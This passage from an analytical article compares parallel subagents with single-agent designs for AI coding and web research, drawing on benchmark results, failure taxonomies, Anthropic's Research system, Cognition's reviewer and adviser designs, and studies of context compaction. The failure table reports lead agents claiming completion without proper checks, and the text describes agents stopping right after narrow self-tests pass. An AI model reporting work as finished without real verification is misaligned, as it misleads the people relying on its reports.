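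Checking each part separately can be enough if every part follows the same contract and the contract covers everything the parts need from each other. Otherwise, the overseer also has to check the combined result, which could be difficult if it is so large that the overseer divided it to avoid checking it as a whole.

### Li and colleagues' comparison of three tools

Li and colleagues provide the largest of these records of parallel subagents at work. They gave each of 354 tasks to Codex (GPT-5.4), Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) and Kimi Code (Kimi K3), once with subagents available and once without, for 2,124 runs. The runs would have cost $20,780 at standard prices.

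A hundred of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, where an agent fixes one issue in an existing repository. The other 254 required much more code. In RepoZero, the agent recreates a library in a different programming language. In NL2Repo, it builds a repository from a written specification, and in ProgramBench, it rebuilds a working program from its documentation and an executable copy. LoopsBench consists of longer projects in which later work depends on earlier work.

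The table shows the percentage of tasks that each tool solved completely, with subagents and then without them.

| Benchmark (tasks) | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified (100) | 71.0 / 71.0 | 59.0 / 83.0 | 59.0 / 77.0 |
| RepoZero (150) | 40.7 / 40.0 | 26.7 / 42.7 | 38.7 / 37.3 |
| NL2Repo (26) | 57.7 / 34.6 | 65.4 / 57.7 | 46.2 / 57.7 |
| ProgramBench (50) | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
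| LoopsBench (28) | 25.0 / 21.4 | 21.4 / 7.1 | 25.0 / 25.0 |

By these rates, Codex solved 154 of the 354 tasks with subagents and 146 without, Claude Code solved 122 with and 164 without, and Kimi Code solved 136 with and 155 without. The drops for Claude Code and Kimi Code were statistically significant, but the gain for Codex was not.

Subagents also increased token use, by a factor of 3.31 in Codex, about 2.4 in Kimi Code and 1.41 in Claude Code. The average run took longer with them in 14 of the 15 combinations of tool and benchmark, although some tasks finished much faster.

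Subagents gave better results on larger projects. Averaged across the tools, they lowered the share of tests passed by 8.3 percentage points on RepoZero but raised it by 4.3 points on LoopsBench, where the finished code is much longer. Larger projects presumably contain more choices that have to match, but any extra conflicts on LoopsBench didn't outweigh the other benefits of subagents.

Li and colleagues ran each task only once per tool and setting, so individual differences may be due to chance. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Codex solved nine tasks only with subagents and nine others only without them. Claude Code's 14.3-point gain on LoopsBench amounts to four tasks. The overall drops are less likely to be due to chance, but the pass rates don't measure how much conflicting choices contributed to them.

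### The 804 recorded failures

To find out what had gone wrong, Li and colleagues examined all 1,062 runs in which subagents were available. They read each trace alongside the same tool's run without subagents, and compared the finished files and test results. Two annotators first developed a set of labels from 50 traces. Two of three annotators then labelled each run independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.77, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

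They found failures in 650 runs and recorded 804 instances, since one run could have several.

| Area | Failure | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Dividing the work | Nobody has a required part | 16 | 2.0% |
| | The decisive work remains sequential | 47 | 5.8% |
| | Parallel work takes time that critical work needs | 166 | 20.6% |
| Managing subagents | Work starts, ends or arrives at the wrong time | 166 | 20.6% |
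| | Nobody takes over a failed subagent's work | 42 | 5.2% |
| | The lead agent waits needlessly or ignores results | 25 | 3.1% |
| Sharing context | A brief omits task requirements | 23 | 2.9% |
| | Related parts have no interface contract | 5 | 0.6% |
| | A handoff loses information or contains too much | 4 | 0.5% |
| | The lead agent claims completion without proper checks | 18 | 2.2% |
| | A retry repeats earlier work | 25 | 3.1% |
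| Sharing files | Agents write to the same or related files | 213 | 26.5% |
| | Agents disturb each other's environment | 54 | 6.7% |

Many of the failures came from poor use of time. When Kimi Code had to rebuild tailspin, a program that highlights log files, it assigned 17 subagents to study the original's behaviour and none to write the new version. The lead agent waited for their reports and ran out of time while planning the implementation, so the result passed none of 785 tests.

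Concurrent writes were the largest group, especially in Codex, where they made up 62.9% of the recorded failures. Missing interface contracts, which include the python-fsutil case, accounted for only five instances across all three tools.

### Why 0.6% isn't the rate of conflicts

The 0.6% is a share of recorded failures, not the rate at which related choices conflict or the share of runs that contain a conflict. The five instances occurred in at most five of the 1,062 runs, or about 0.5%, but not every run gave subagents a chance to make conflicting choices in parallel. In 24.3% of its runs, for example, Codex created subagents that never worked at the same time.

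The study's count probably leaves out style conflicts. None of its 28 detailed failure patterns covers mismatches in naming, visual design or code patterns, and functional tests would rarely reveal them. Annotators read the traces and could record faults that passed every test, as they did when a brief omitted a package's export requirement. But they were looking for coordination failures, and two different ways of writing a loop wouldn't normally count as one.

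Lead agents also repair some conflicts before the end of a run. The python-fsutil clash left a clear record because it caused nine test failures at once. But if a lead agent noticed a mismatched argument while connecting two files and corrected it immediately, an annotator might see only ordinary integration work. Leaving out these repairs is reasonable when evaluating only the finished program, but it leads to an underestimate of how often subagents disagree.

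Some conflicts also carry other labels. A Codex subagent that replaced test5.rs had chosen a different module layout from the lead agent's, but Li and colleagues present this as a case of concurrent writes. The case of two subagents choosing the same temporary folder is an example of a disturbed environment. A case labeled as a missing owner can also involve a conflict, if two agents each assumed that the other would supply a component. Together with missing contracts, these labels cover 288 instances, or about 36% of the total. Many of these instances may involve no conflicting choices, and the published counts don't separate them from those that do.

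Other runs ended before the parts were combined. The two most common detailed patterns were using up the time budget on too many subagents, with 154 instances, and stopping subagents early, with 128. If a lead agent never combines the parts, a conflict between them can't cause a test failure. Fixing these timing problems could therefore reduce the other failures but make interface conflicts more visible.

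All of this suggests that 0.6% understates how often subagents make incompatible choices, but it doesn't give a better figure. Xia and colleagues obtained two very different figures. They first took pairs of code changes that developers had made to Django, a widely used web framework, where both changes edited at least one of the same files. Agents then redid each change separately, and only one of 834 runs on 417 pairs showed interference.

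In another experiment, a script changed the name, required arguments or return type of a real Django function while an agent wrote code that used the old version. Interference occurred in 105 of 108 runs (97%).

Neither result estimates how often conflicts usually occur. The 417 pairs excluded changes with textual conflicts, and developers had already reviewed the original changes, so the tasks may have been unusually compatible. The second experiment deliberately changed something the agent depended on. Xia and colleagues say that measuring the ordinary rate would require records of parallel work from before anyone had reviewed or repaired it. Li and colleagues have released records of their 2,124 runs, which could be used to start counting the conflicts their lead agents fixed during the runs.

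## Parallel reading in Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's Research feature uses subagents that only read, which Yan warned can still return contradictory answers. The feature answers a question by searching the web and any email, calendar and documents the user has connected. It began as a beta for some paying users in April 2025, according to Anthropic's *Claude takes research to new places* (2025). Anthropic explained in its engineering post of 13 June how several agents divide the searching.

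### From a question to a cited report

One of Anthropic's examples is a request for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent plans its approach, saves the plan to memory, and then decides how many subagents the question needs. Early lead agents sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query, so Anthropic added rules to the instructions about how many to use. Under these rules, a simple fact needs one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison might need two to four subagents making 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might need more than ten subagents.

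The lead agent usually starts three to five subagents at once. Willison's blog post *Anthropic* (2025) quotes an example prompt in which the lead agent typically uses three subagents and leaves any extensive searching to them. For the board question, the lead agent might give each subagent a group of companies.

Each subagent then searches on its own. It begins with short, broad queries, judges the quality of what it finds, looks for gaps and chooses a narrower query. It often uses three or more tools at once. The pages it reads stay in its own context, and it returns only condensed findings. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether they answer the question. If they don't, it can revise its strategy or start more subagents.

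Once the lead agent has enough information, a citation agent reads the report and the source documents to decide where the citations belong. Anthropic reported that running subagents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% for complex queries, compared with its early agents, which ran one search after another.

### What the 90.2% figure measures

On an internal evaluation, a system with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is presumably a relative improvement, so if the single agent scored 40, the full system would have scored about 76. If the maximum score was 100, the single agent must have scored below 53.

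The evaluation is not public, and Anthropic presented the figure as evidence that its system is especially good at questions with many independent directions. On the board question, a typical case, the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed to find the answer. A large gain on such questions doesn't imply a similar gain when each search depends on the one before.

The multi-agent system probably also used far more tokens than the single agent. In Anthropic's data, an agent used on average about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. To isolate the benefit of dividing the work, Anthropic would have had to give the single agent the same number of tokens, perhaps by running it several times and combining its answers.

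In another Anthropic analysis, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. These correlations don't prove that extra tokens caused the better scores, but Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems "work mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

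That is still an advantage, because each subagent had its own context window, while a single agent with a 200,000-token window couldn't simply read four times as much. The 90.2% figure therefore supports using parallel subagents to read more, but it shows little about how well they coordinate.

#### Later comparisons

Anthropic later compared the two designs using the same model for both. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported 86.6% accuracy on BrowseComp for a lead agent with subagents, 2.8 percentage points above the best single-agent result. On DeepSearchQA, where an agent has to compile complete lists of answers, the scores were 92.5% with subagents and 91.3% without, but some of that difference may be noise because the single-agent figure came from one run. The BrowseComp gap was wider for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 82.07% with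 subagents and 74.01% without (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026).

These gaps are much smaller than 90.2%, but the benchmarks differ, and a model that already scores 84% has little room to improve. The single agent had also become better at using a large token budget. Opus 4.6 could compact its context and keep working, so it no longer needed subagents to read more than one context window could hold. Its BrowseComp accuracy rose as Anthropic raised the token limit from 1 million to 10 million, though Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, didn't benefit from a higher limit.

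Even these comparisons didn't hold total token use equal. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tried to equalize thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning. They compared one agent with several multi-agent designs on questions that require combining several facts. In the design most like Anthropic's, a planner split each question into roughly independent subtasks, workers solved these in parallel, and an aggregator combined the results. With 500 thinking tokens, this design averaged 34.2% accuracy across four models and two sets of questions, while the single agent averaged 39.0%. With 100 tokens, it did better than the single agent, but the models produced no useful reasoning in either design.

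Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that agents pass to each other. If M is made only from C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Summarising C can lose information about the answer but can't add any. An agent that has C could also write M for itself and reason from that, so if it uses its context perfectly, it can always do at least as well.

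In web research, however, each subagent reads pages that the lead agent hasn't opened, so its report can contain information the lead agent doesn't have. A single agent that read all the same pages would regain the advantage only if it could use them all well, and Tran and Kiela expect that advantage to shrink when a context is long or noisy. Their result is a good reason not to split a problem that already fits comfortably in one context, but it is much less relevant to the board question, where most of the work is finding and reading pages.

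### The semiconductor shortage

Three of Anthropic's early subagents received the brief "research the semiconductor shortage". One took it to mean the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while the other two duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

The brief didn't specify which shortage the lead agent meant or which subagent should cover what. Each subagent had to choose a period itself, which is as much an implicit decision as choosing a function's return type. Two of them chose the same period, but their agreement didn't help because the lead agent needed them to research different things.

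The damage was probably modest. The lead agent would have received one report about 2021 and two about 2025, and could have seen from the dates that the subagents had covered different periods. It could then have discarded the period the user hadn't asked about, merged the overlapping reports and sent another subagent to fill any gap. The system would have wasted time and tokens, but the reports wouldn't have prevented the lead agent from writing a sound answer.

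After cases like this, Anthropic adopted its four-part format for briefs. For the semiconductor question, one such brief might read:

- Objective: find out which chips carmakers couldn't get in 2021, and why.
- Output format: a dated list of causes, with a source for each.
- Tools and sources: use web search, and prefer company filings and trade statistics to news articles.
- Boundaries: stop at the end of 2022, because another subagent is covering current supply chains.

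The first subagent would have known from the objective whether 2021 was the right period, and the boundaries would have kept the other two from overlapping. Guidance on sources addresses a different problem. Human testers noticed that the early agents consistently chose content farms, sites that mass-produce pages to rank well in search engines, over more authoritative sources such as academic papers. The lead agent can use the output format to tell all its subagents to use the same units, dates or definitions.

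Anthropic didn't report how much the longer briefs reduced duplicated work. The company found that small changes to the lead agent could unpredictably change its subagents' behaviour, so a lead agent that follows the four-part rule may still write a brief that a subagent misunderstands.

### Why reading tolerates divergence

Suppose two research subagents disagree about when the chip shortage ended. The lead agent receives both reports in its context and can compare their sources, keep one date, or tell the user that the sources disagree. It can also leave out a finding without affecting the others.

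A lead agent has less freedom with a function in a program. If other code calls the function, the lead agent can't discard it without writing a replacement, and it can't keep two versions that return different types under the same name. It has to make the parts compatible for the program to work.

Divergence can even improve research. Anthropic lists separate exploration as a benefit of subagents because it reduces path dependency, the tendency of early discoveries to determine where an agent looks next. If one subagent follows company filings and another follows trade statistics, the lead agent gets more information than if both used the same source. There is no similar benefit when two programmers choose different data formats for the same file.

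The lead agent also combines the subagents' findings into a single answer, so the subagents don't have to agree on section order, level of detail or tone. They search in parallel, but the lead agent makes most of the choices that have to match, which keeps those choices in one context.

Anthropic makes a related point in the appendix to its post: agents that change files or databases can alter the conditions for every later step, while read-only research doesn't create these dependencies. The appendix is discussing how to evaluate agents over long conversations, but the distinction also helps explain why Anthropic's parallel subagents could work with so little contact.

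The appendix also recommends that subagents save outputs such as code, reports and charts to a separate store and give the lead agent only a reference, so that details aren't lost when the lead agent retells them. This makes the distinction between parallel reading and parallel writing less clear. If the lead agent puts several of these files into a finished product unchanged, the subagents have written parts of that product in parallel. Two charts might then use different colours for the same company, even though both subagents only did research.

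### When two correct figures don't add up

Parallel reading is also less safe when the lead agent has to calculate something from several findings. For example, a user might ask for the combined 2024 revenue of two chipmakers, A and B, and the lead agent might send one subagent to research each company.

Company A's fiscal year runs from July to June. The first subagent finds the company's annual report and returns $10 billion for fiscal 2024. Company B reports by calendar year, and the second subagent returns $20 billion. The lead agent adds the figures and writes that the companies earned $30 billion in 2024.

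Both subagents copied their figures correctly, but the total covers no single year. Suppose company A was growing quickly. It earned $2 billion in each of the last two quarters of 2023, $3 billion in each of the first two quarters of 2024, and $4 billion in each of the last two:

- Fiscal 2024: 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = $10 billion
- Calendar 2024: 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 = $14 billion

The combined revenue for calendar 2024 was therefore $34 billion, so the lead agent's answer is $4 billion too low. The two definitions of "2024" conflict as integers and strings did in the python-fsutil case.

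The citation agent might not catch the error, because each figure has a good source. The mistake also might not lower the system's score in testing. Anthropic used a language model to grade answers for factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and efficient use of tools. The grader might flag the total because no source contains it, but both figures behind it would match their sources.

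Subagents that can't edit anything can still make conflicting decisions, and whether those conflicts cause problems depends on how the lead agent uses the findings. If it lists the two revenues in a table with the period beside each, the different definitions do no harm. If it adds them, compares them or calculates a growth rate, the definitions have to match. Subagents compiling a list of board members need to agree on much less, since the names at one company don't depend on those at another. They would mainly have to agree on a date, in case someone joined or left a board during the year.

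This kind of conflict is usually easier to prevent or repair than a clash in code. The lead agent could require every subagent to report the start and end dates for each revenue figure. It could then spot the mismatch before adding the figures and request company A's quarterly results. But the lead agent has to anticipate the need for these dates. Otherwise, the first subagent might shorten "fiscal year ended 30 June 2024" to "2024", leaving the detail that reveals the conflict in its own context, which the lead agent never reads.

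### Where Anthropic and Cognition agreed

Both companies were cautious about parallel coding, although the titles of their June 2025 posts suggest a direct disagreement. Anthropic wrote that multi-agent systems were a poor fit for work in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another. It gave coding as an example because most coding tasks have fewer parts that can truly run in parallel than research does. It added that agents were "not yet great at coordinating and delegating to other agents in real time". Yan had made a similar point the day before.

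Their reasons differed slightly. Yan worried about choices that nobody had settled in advance, while Anthropic emphasised shared context and dependencies. In practice, both concerns apply to much the same tasks. Subagents writing two functions that depend on each other must agree on many details, whereas subagents writing reports on two unrelated companies must agree on few.

The companies disagreed more about whether subagents that only read are worth using. Yan advised developers to avoid parallel designs by default, while Anthropic thought a valuable enough question justified the extra tokens. Its post persuaded Willison, who had been sceptical of running several prompts in parallel when one carefully written prompt could usually do something useful. He thought the main benefit was that each subtask had its own context, so the system could read far more than 200,000 tokens.

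Anthropic's results are consistent with Yan's argument about conflicting choices, because the system did well on tasks that require few shared choices and the company excluded most of the tasks that require many. But the results are evidence against a blanket rule to avoid parallel subagents, because in one example the subagents found answers that a single agent missed.

### Anthropic's later guidance

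Anthropic later became more specific, and in some ways more cautious, about when to use several agents. Its guide *Building multi-agent systems* advises developers to start with a single agent. The company had seen teams spend months on elaborate multi-agent systems and then find that a better prompt for one agent worked just as well. In its own tests, multi-agent versions typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. The ratio implied by its 2025 data falls within that range.

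The guide recommends several agents in three situations:

- A subtask would fill the main context with irrelevant material. A customer support agent might need one line from an order history that runs to thousands of tokens, so a subagent reads the history and returns that line.
- The work divides into independent parts, especially searches across a large amount of information.
- One agent has too many tools or conflicting instructions. An agent with more than 20 tools often struggles to choose the right one.

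The guide also describes the main benefit of parallel work as thoroughness, not speed, because multi-agent systems do so much more computation that they often take longer overall than a single agent. This is compatible with the 90% time saving in 2025 because that figure compared parallel searches with sequential ones, not a large system with a single agent that does less computation.

When teams divide work among agents, Anthropic recommends splitting it by the context each part requires. Separate agents can research Asian and European markets, or build two software components that already have a well-defined interface. But the agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because its context already includes the reasons for its choices. In one experiment with a separate planner, implementer, tester and reviewer, the subagents used more tokens on coordination than on the work.

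The python-fsutil run split the work in the way this guidance advises against, although the problem might have stayed hidden longer if the function's author had also written the tests.

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (April 2026) still recommended a lead agent with subagents as the starting point for most uses, but identified the lead agent as a bottleneck. If one subagent finds something another needs, the lead agent has to recognise the connection and pass the information on, and details can be lost in the process.

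For collaborative research, the post suggests a shared store in which every agent can read and add findings. An agent searching academic papers might identify an important researcher, and an agent studying the industry could immediately look into that researcher's company. In the 2025 system, the second agent would have had to wait for the lead agent to collect the first one's report and start a new search. However, two agents using a shared store can keep responding to each other's entries without getting closer to an answer, so Anthropic advises developers to set a clear stopping rule.

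### What has changed since 2025

Anthropic still offers Research on its paid plans. Its help page, *Use research on Claude*, describes "multiple searches that build on each other" and doesn't mention subagents. Anthropic used the same phrase in the April 2025 launch announcement, two months before it published the details of its multi-agent system, so the omission isn't good evidence that it has abandoned the design.

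Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list no redesign since August 2025, although Anthropic could have changed how the feature works without announcing it. The models have changed, since Anthropic removed Opus 4, the lead agent in the 2025 evaluation, from Claude's model menu in January 2026. The 90.2% figure therefore describes an older system, even if the division of work is the same.

Anthropic has also extended the design to other kinds of work. In May 2026, it began a public beta that lets developers build systems with a lead agent and specialised subagents, according to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*. The agents have separate contexts but share a file system, and up to 25 threads can run at once. A lead agent can, for example, assign code review and test writing to different subagents at the same time.

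Anthropic has also moved into parallel coding, which it treated cautiously in 2025. On 17 September 2026, it announced a new version of Projects, in beta in Claude Code (*Projects redesigned*, 2026). A coordinator divides a project among parallel threads, reviews their outputs and assembles the result, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic aggiorna Projects*, an Italian news report. Each thread works on its own branch and copy of the repository, and if two threads change the same code, the overlap appears as a merge conflict. Git wouldn't flag a clash like the one between the price cache and the bulk update, which merged cleanly, so the coordinator would have to find it through review or testing.

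## Keeping all writing in one agent

The main attraction of a single-threaded design, in which one agent takes every action in sequence, is that the agent's earlier choices are in its context when it takes the next step. It doesn't have to describe them to another agent, and no other agent can make a competing choice in the meantime. If a single agent had written both the permissions function and its tests in the python-fsutil run, the return type would have been in its context when it began the tests.

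A looser, single-writer design lets several agents read, advise or review, but allows only one to change the product. Cognition recommended the stricter design in June 2025 and described two versions of the single-writer design in April 2026.

### What a continuous context doesn't guarantee

An agent can overlook an earlier choice that is still in its context. Models tend to make worse decisions as their context grows, an effect known as context rot. For example, an agent that chose a return type 300 steps ago may have since read test logs, search results and dozens of files, so the line that sets the type is now a tiny part of its context. The agent may then write a new function that returns strings where the old one returned integers.

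A single agent can also break its own finished work. *LoopsBench* (2026) checks for this by keeping the tests for each completed unit active while the agent builds later ones. The best combination of model and tool solved only 25% of the tasks. The other 75% includes every kind of failure, but Lyu and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence that agents in resumed sessions break units they had already completed.

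On a long task, the agent's context eventually fills up. In one 20-hour coding session in Lyu and colleagues' study, the agent had to compact its context 15 times. From the first compaction on, the context no longer contained all its earlier choices.

### Compressing the history

For very long tasks, Yan suggested using a second model to compress the agent's history into "key details, events, and decisions". He warned that this is hard because developers have to work out which information will matter later. Cognition had fine-tuned a smaller model to do this. Even with compression, he expected an agent to reach a limit eventually.

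Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, write the process as a rule that applies after every step. If z is the agent's current context, a its latest action, o the result, B the length limit and C the compressor, the next context is

z + a + o, if that is no longer than B

C(z + a + o), otherwise

where + joins pieces of text. Once C has run, its summary is the agent's only record of what came before, and the next compression starts from that summary. A decision that one summary omits will be missing from all the later ones unless the agent comes across it again.

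Small losses can therefore add up. If each compression had an independent 95% chance of preserving a given decision, the decision would survive 15 compressions only about 46% of the time. The 95% figure is hypothetical, and the real decline may be slower because a decision that has survived several summaries is probably prominent enough to survive the next.

#### When the summary leaves out a decision

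An agent that has lost a decision is in much the same position as a parallel subagent that never knew about it. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a team that recorded a decision about timestamps in a wiki its agent didn't load. When the team asked for a refund feature, the agent stored refund times in the server's local timezone, the most common pattern in its training data. Such code looks plausible, and the team may not notice the problem for weeks. The result would be the same if the agent had known the decision but a summary had dropped it.

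A single writer has one advantage over a parallel subagent because its earlier code is already on disk, where it can check what it chose if it thinks to look. But code usually shows what a function returns without explaining why, so the agent may undo a choice it made for a good reason.

Compaction often loses users' instructions. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) measured how well compactors keep side constraints, which are instructions given alongside the main task. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of the constraints that occurred naturally in coding sessions. Compactors kept more when the context was shorter and stayed on one topic, and when the user repeated the constraint, placed it near the end or phrased it as a direct, strict rule. An agent's implicit decisions have few of these advantages, since nobody states them as rules or repeats them. Compactors may well drop them even more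 often, but the study didn't measure this.

The summaries rarely contradict what the user asked for. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to compare 269 constraints from real coding conversations with the next summary. People had confirmed that all 269 were still in force, and the model judged that the summary contradicted only three. Omissions are harder to notice than contradictions because nothing in the summary shows the agent that something is missing.

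Compression can also make an agent lose its place in a task. Min and colleagues tested this in AppWorld, a set of simulated applications where an agent can look up any fact it has forgotten. With context limits of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, summarising the history worked no better than deleting the oldest part. Just after a compression, the agent attempted more actions that the applications rejected, then repeated calls it had already made. Summaries were clearly better only under the tightest limit, where the agent solved 72.8% of tasks with summaries and 42.2% with deletion. Coding agents have much longer contexts, so the effect may be smaller for them.

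The compressor also has to predict what the agent will need. *Slipstream* (2026) notes that information that seems incidental can become necessary later. Compressing at fixed intervals makes this harder because it often interrupts a subtask, according to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026). *AutoCompact* (2026) instead trains a coding agent to choose when to compact, after finishing a stage of the work, and keeps the original task unchanged. Pass rates fell when the researchers ignored the trained agent's requests to compact, so the compaction itself was helping.

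Another option is to store important constraints outside the summary. *Lost in Context Compaction* proposes a small model that reads the user's messages and records constraints in a separate register, which substantially improved retention. A similar register could hold an agent's own design choices, but a model would have to find them in the agent's code and tool calls rather than in the user's messages. The agent may also ignore a constraint it still has.

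### A reviewer with no shared context

In the first of Cognition's single-writer designs, Devin writes a change and a separate agent, Devin Review, checks the pull request (a proposed change to a shared repository) for bugs. Devin decides which findings to act on, and the two can repeat this cycle several times before a person looks at the pull request.

Cognition reports that Devin Review catches an average of two bugs in each pull request Devin writes, and that roughly 58% of them are severe. Severe bugs include logic errors, missing edge cases and security vulnerabilities. These are the company's own figures for a product it sells, and Yan doesn't say how many reports were false alarms or how Cognition judged severity.

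He says the loop works best if the two agents share no context beforehand. The reviewer sees only the changed code and has to work out what it does, so it can question something Devin accepted because the user asked for it, such as an insecure way of storing passwords. It also has a short context, whereas Devin may have spent hours reading files and running commands.

The reviewer's findings go back to Devin, which still has the user's instructions and its own earlier decisions. Devin can reject a finding that would undo something the user wanted. Yan considers this filter essential because without it the agents might loop endlessly or do work that nobody requested.

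The reviewer reads the whole change, so it can find some conflicts that separate checks of each part would miss. In the permissions case, it could detect that the function and the test conflict, but it couldn't tell which type the user had asked for, so Devin would have to determine that from its own context.

Independent evidence for the clean context is weaker than Yan's account suggests. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five deliberate errors. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors that a reviewer finds with the share of its reports that are correct:

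| What the reviewer saw | F1 |
|---|---:|
| Only the finished piece | 28.6% |
| The finished piece and the original prompt | 23.8% |
| The full session that produced the piece | 27.1% |
| The full session and a first review | 21.7% |

The clean reviewer significantly outperformed only the second review in the same session. The experiment therefore supports starting a new session for a second review, but it doesn't show that a first reviewer should work without the history. Even the clean reviewer missed 73% of the errors.

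### A stronger model as adviser

In Cognition's other design, called "smart friend", a cheap, fast model does the writing and can call a more capable model for help. Cognition tried this in its code editor Windsurf in October 2025, with its own SWE-1.5 as the writer and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the adviser.

The writer sends the adviser a copy of its full context. If it sent only the parts it selected as relevant, it might omit an earlier decision, and the adviser could then recommend something that conflicts with that decision. Yan found that broad questions, such as "what should I do?", worked better than narrow ones because the stronger model could choose what to discuss.

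A fork contains only what the writer has seen. If the writer never opened an important file, the adviser should tell it to read the file and ask again. Yan found that models tend to make up theories about the file instead. He also encourages advisers to raise problems that the writer didn't ask about.

SWE-1.5 was poor at recognising when it needed help and at knowing what to ask, so the pairing closed only a small part of the performance gap. SWE-1.6 did better but still fell short of what Cognition wanted. The design worked well between two strong models, Claude and GPT, where the writer mainly had to decide which model was better at a particular subtask, such as debugging. Yan reports gains on the hardest problems but gives no figures.

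*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) has more encouraging results for weaker writers. Its method, ARIA, learns when the weaker model should consult the stronger one, without retraining either. On three benchmarks, it closed 44% to 81% of the performance gap between them at less than half the cost of using only the stronger model. The failures suggest the weaker model could make better use of the advice it gets.

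An adviser's suggestion can conflict with an earlier choice, but the suggestion does no harm unless the writer acts on it. This protection is harder to maintain on larger jobs, where Cognition also uses a manager that assigns work to child agents.

### One agent or several on whole programs

Lyu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between an agent working alone and one that may use subagents. They had Codex build whole programs and libraries from scratch, using 30 randomly chosen tasks from NL2Repo and 30 from ProgramBench, each set split evenly among easy, medium and hard tasks. In the multi-agent setup, the prompt allowed the lead agent to delegate but didn't require it to. A run ended when the agent declared the work complete, or after four hours.

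The table gives the results without and then with subagents. The score is the average percentage of hidden tests passed.

| Benchmark and model | Score | Cost per run | Minutes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7 / 70.6 | $3.02 / $11.56 | 27 / 19 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2 / 77.4 | $5.69 / $18.32 | 39 / 40 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5 / 71.0 | $1.77 / $5.52 | 18 / 24 |
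| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5 / 84.2 | $5.50 / $14.30 | 61 / 52 |

Subagents added about 1 to 5 points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. (The researchers priced all three models at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, so differences in cost reflect differences in token use.) At equal cost, the single agent matched or beat the multi-agent setup. For example, after $3 of spending per GPT-5.6 Sol run on ProgramBench, the single agent averaged 67.6%, while the multi-agent setup hadn't yet passed any tests.

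The gains are small compared with the variation between runs. Each setup had only one to three runs per task. Two GPT-5.6 Sol runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average, and repeating the comparison reversed which setup did better on 10 of the 30 tasks. More than half of the gain with GPT-6.1 Sol came from one task, where the single agent scored 13.0% and the multi-agent setup scored 87.7%.

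Subagents helped more on hard ProgramBench tasks than on easy and medium ones. The median gain on hard tasks was 2.0 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.6 with GPT-6 Sol and 8.4 with GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with 1.7, 0.6 and 1.0 points on the others. NL2Repo didn't show this pattern.

The GPT-5.6 Sol results on ProgramBench provide little evidence about parallel writing, because the multi-agent runs in effect used a single-writer design. In the 30 multi-agent runs behind the table, the lead agents started 331 subagents, and only two of these wrote any of the product's code. The others mostly ran the original program and reported how it behaved, while the lead agent wrote the code.

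The two later models did write in parallel. On four hard tasks, subagents wrote 19% to 88% of the final lines with GPT-6 Sol and 42% to 72% with GPT-6.1 Sol. On the random ProgramBench tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol had the largest average gain from subagents, 4.7 points, but its median gain was only 1.5 points. GPT-6 Sol gained 1.5 points on average, about as little as GPT-5.6 Sol. Parallel writing didn't lower either model's average score, but it didn't reliably bring a larger gain.

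A smaller replication used Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, with ten tasks from each benchmark and one run per setup. On ProgramBench, subagents raised the average from 90.7% to 95.5% at 3.1 times the cost. On NL2Repo, the average fell from 94.4% to 90.5%, mainly because the multi-agent run on one task omitted helper code that the hidden tests needed.

### Why subagents helped on hard tasks

Lyu and colleagues found evidence that subagents could raise the score through more checking, fresh contexts and more modular code. They tested the first two by giving each to a single agent.

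#### More checking before stopping

The single agent often stopped too soon. The researchers read the final steps of 17 GPT-5.6 Sol runs on seven hard tasks, and every run ended just after one of the agent's own checks passed. These checks could be very narrow. When the agent rebuilt skeema, a database tool, it never tested its version with a working database.

The researchers then added a "probe sentence" to the single agent's prompt, telling the agent to try all of the original program's commands and options before writing any code, record the outputs, and check its own version against them before finishing. The table shows the average results on 16 hard ProgramBench tasks.

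| Model | Single agent's score | Change with subagents | Change with probe sentence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +8.8 | +6.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +6.0 | +0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | +2.8 | −1.5 |

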